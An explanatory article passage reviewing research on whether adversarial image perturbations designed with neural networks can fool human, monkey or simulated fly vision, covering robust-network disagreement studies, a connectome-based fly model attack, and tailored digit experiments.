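*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that this stimulation steered the behaviour of two macaques performing a recognition task. So a change in high-level visual activity can change a judgement. But the stimulation was electrical, and nobody has shown that the nearly invisible image changes that alter the activity of IT neurons also change judgements.

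### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Robust networks are useful stand-ins, but they don't categorize pictures as people do. On pictures that Reznik and colleagues designed to make pairs of robust networks disagree, each network matched people's answers no better than chance, while other people's majority answer matched them about 86% of the time. To make each picture, the researchers chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and adjusted the input of an image generator until one network confidently gave the first answer and the other gave the second. The search used only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking couldn't interfere with it.

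Ambiguous pictures don't explain the difference. When people said they were certain, the networks still matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers.

Although the networks' average had to be close to 50%, one network could still have scored well above it. The researchers simulated people whose answers followed one network's predictions, with realistic variation between individuals. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers, even on pictures designed to target it. No network came near this with real people's answers.

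The networks did better on pictures that targeted other networks, matching people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Among 17 further robust networks, the researchers found no sign that the more robust ones were closer to people, so a network that scores better on robustness tests may not be a better stand-in for people.

### How attacks can transfer when boundaries differ

Suppose a person and a network each classify pictures as cat or dog using a weighted sum of the picture's features, and the two sets of weights point in directions 60 degrees apart. A change that moves a picture straight towards "cat" for the network also moves it towards "cat" for the person, but only half as far, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. An attacker can make up the difference by doubling the change.

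The person and the network still have different boundaries. If pictures are spread evenly in all directions, the two disagree on 60/180, or one-third, of them, so someone who searches for disagreements can find as many as they like. The attack instead exploits what the same two observers have in common.

The figures in this example are close to those from the experiments, in which people needed about twice the change and the 17 further networks agreed with them 67.3% of the time. The match is mostly luck, since neither human vision nor a deep network is a weighted sum and the pictures in the experiment weren't spread evenly. But the logic doesn't depend on the exact angle.

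Reznik and colleagues add a reason why the boundaries should differ most on unusual pictures. Adversarial training requires a network to keep the same answer within a small distance of each training photograph, but it does not directly constrain where the boundary runs further out. The generated pictures did not have to stay close to any photograph, yet people often agreed about them.

Attacks designed using a network can therefore find only the human weaknesses that the network shares. Gaziv and colleagues emphasise that the 90% and 60% in the animal experiment are minimum estimates of what a designed change of that size can do. Changes designed using a better model of human vision might have a larger effect even if they were smaller.

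### Full access to a model of a fly

One participant in the 2015 discussion suggested trying the idea on a simulated mouse, and the closest attempt so far used a simulated fly. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a network of 45,669 model neurons, connected according to a map of the fly's visual system. An added artificial classifier used the network's activity to decide whether an approaching object would hit the fly. With access to every parameter, the researchers changed the pattern on the object's surface until the classifier failed to detect the coming collision.

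They then looked for what the attack exploited. Flies detect motion partly by comparing the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. For an inner point i and an outer point j, with brightness C measured relative to the whole view, the comparison is the average of

C_i(t − τ) · C_j(t) − C_j(t − τ) · C_i(t)

where τ is a short delay. As an object approaches, its image expands, so the outer point soon repeats what the inner one registered and the average is positive. The adversarial patterns made it negative. When the researchers chose patterns only to lower this quantity, without using the network at all, the estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3.

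A known illusion reverses the same quantity. When the light and dark parts of a moving pattern swap from one frame to the next, flies turn the wrong way and people see the motion backwards. In the model, the illusion and the attack disturbed the motion-detecting neurons in a similar way. This is the best evidence so far that an attack with full access to a model can reveal a weakness in a real animal. But nobody has shown the adversarial patterns to live flies, and the model lacks the neurons a fly uses to detect approaching objects and trigger its escape.

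Full access to a model doesn't guarantee a successful attack either. *FlyHack* (2026) tried to reverse the direction of motion that such models output by changing the pixels of a film. For full-contrast patterns, no attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.5 (the L-infinity limit) reversed the output of any of ten fly models, although attacks did reverse the output of three of six ordinary networks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks and let the attacker change different things.

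### Attacks that remain untested on people

Nobody appears to have altered a clear photograph step by step, using one person's own answers, until that person misread it. Guo and colleagues proposed an experiment of this kind in 2022, modelled on their six-day loop with the monkey. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person may have weaknesses of their own, which attacks designed for networks would not reveal.

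Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, have come closest to an attack tailored to one person. Eighteen people each labelled about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits, and the researchers tuned a separate network to each person's answers. They then generated digits meant to split two particular people, so that one would see a 3, for example, and the other a 7. The pair split between the two intended answers about 3 percentage points more often than on the first set of digits. When they did split this way, each person gave the answer meant for them about 12 points more often than before. So networks can learn something about an individual's perceptual boundaries from a few hundred answers. But these digits were ambiguous from the start, so the result doesn't show that a tailored attack could change how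 someone sees a clear picture.

Such an attack would be slow without a good model. Measuring a shift from 50% to 52% in one person's choices with a standard error of one point takes about 2,500 answers, and that tests only one of 150,528 directions of change. A network has to narrow the search first, and the person's answers can then correct it.

Longer viewing is also untested, since the animal photographs stayed on the screen for at most 800 milliseconds. With unlimited time, people might notice that the apparent frog has a dog's legs, or they might still see a frog. Asking them what the camera originally photographed would also help, because someone may recognise a doctored picture of a dog and still choose "frog" as the best description.

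Free eye movement makes an attack harder, because each glance puts a different part of the scene at the centre of the eye. The 2025 study by Gaziv and colleagues imitated eye movement by showing monkeys sequences of eight crops from one scene, each for about 180 milliseconds, and the perturbations still changed the neurons' responses. But the monkeys kept their eyes still, and the researchers had prepared a separate perturbation for each crop. During real viewing, a device such as the augmented-reality glasses the researchers suggest would have to predict where the eye will land and alter the view in time. Their model predicted that adding the same perturbation to every picture would have no consistent effect.

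The strongest form of the lion question is whether someone can be given a lasting false belief about a real object. Participants in the experiments on people looked at pictures on a screen and couldn't check them. Someone who doubts what a real object is can walk around it, touch it or wait for it to move. An attacker would need an object that deceives people from every angle and distance, as the printed turtle did a network, and nobody has built one by optimising it against human vision.
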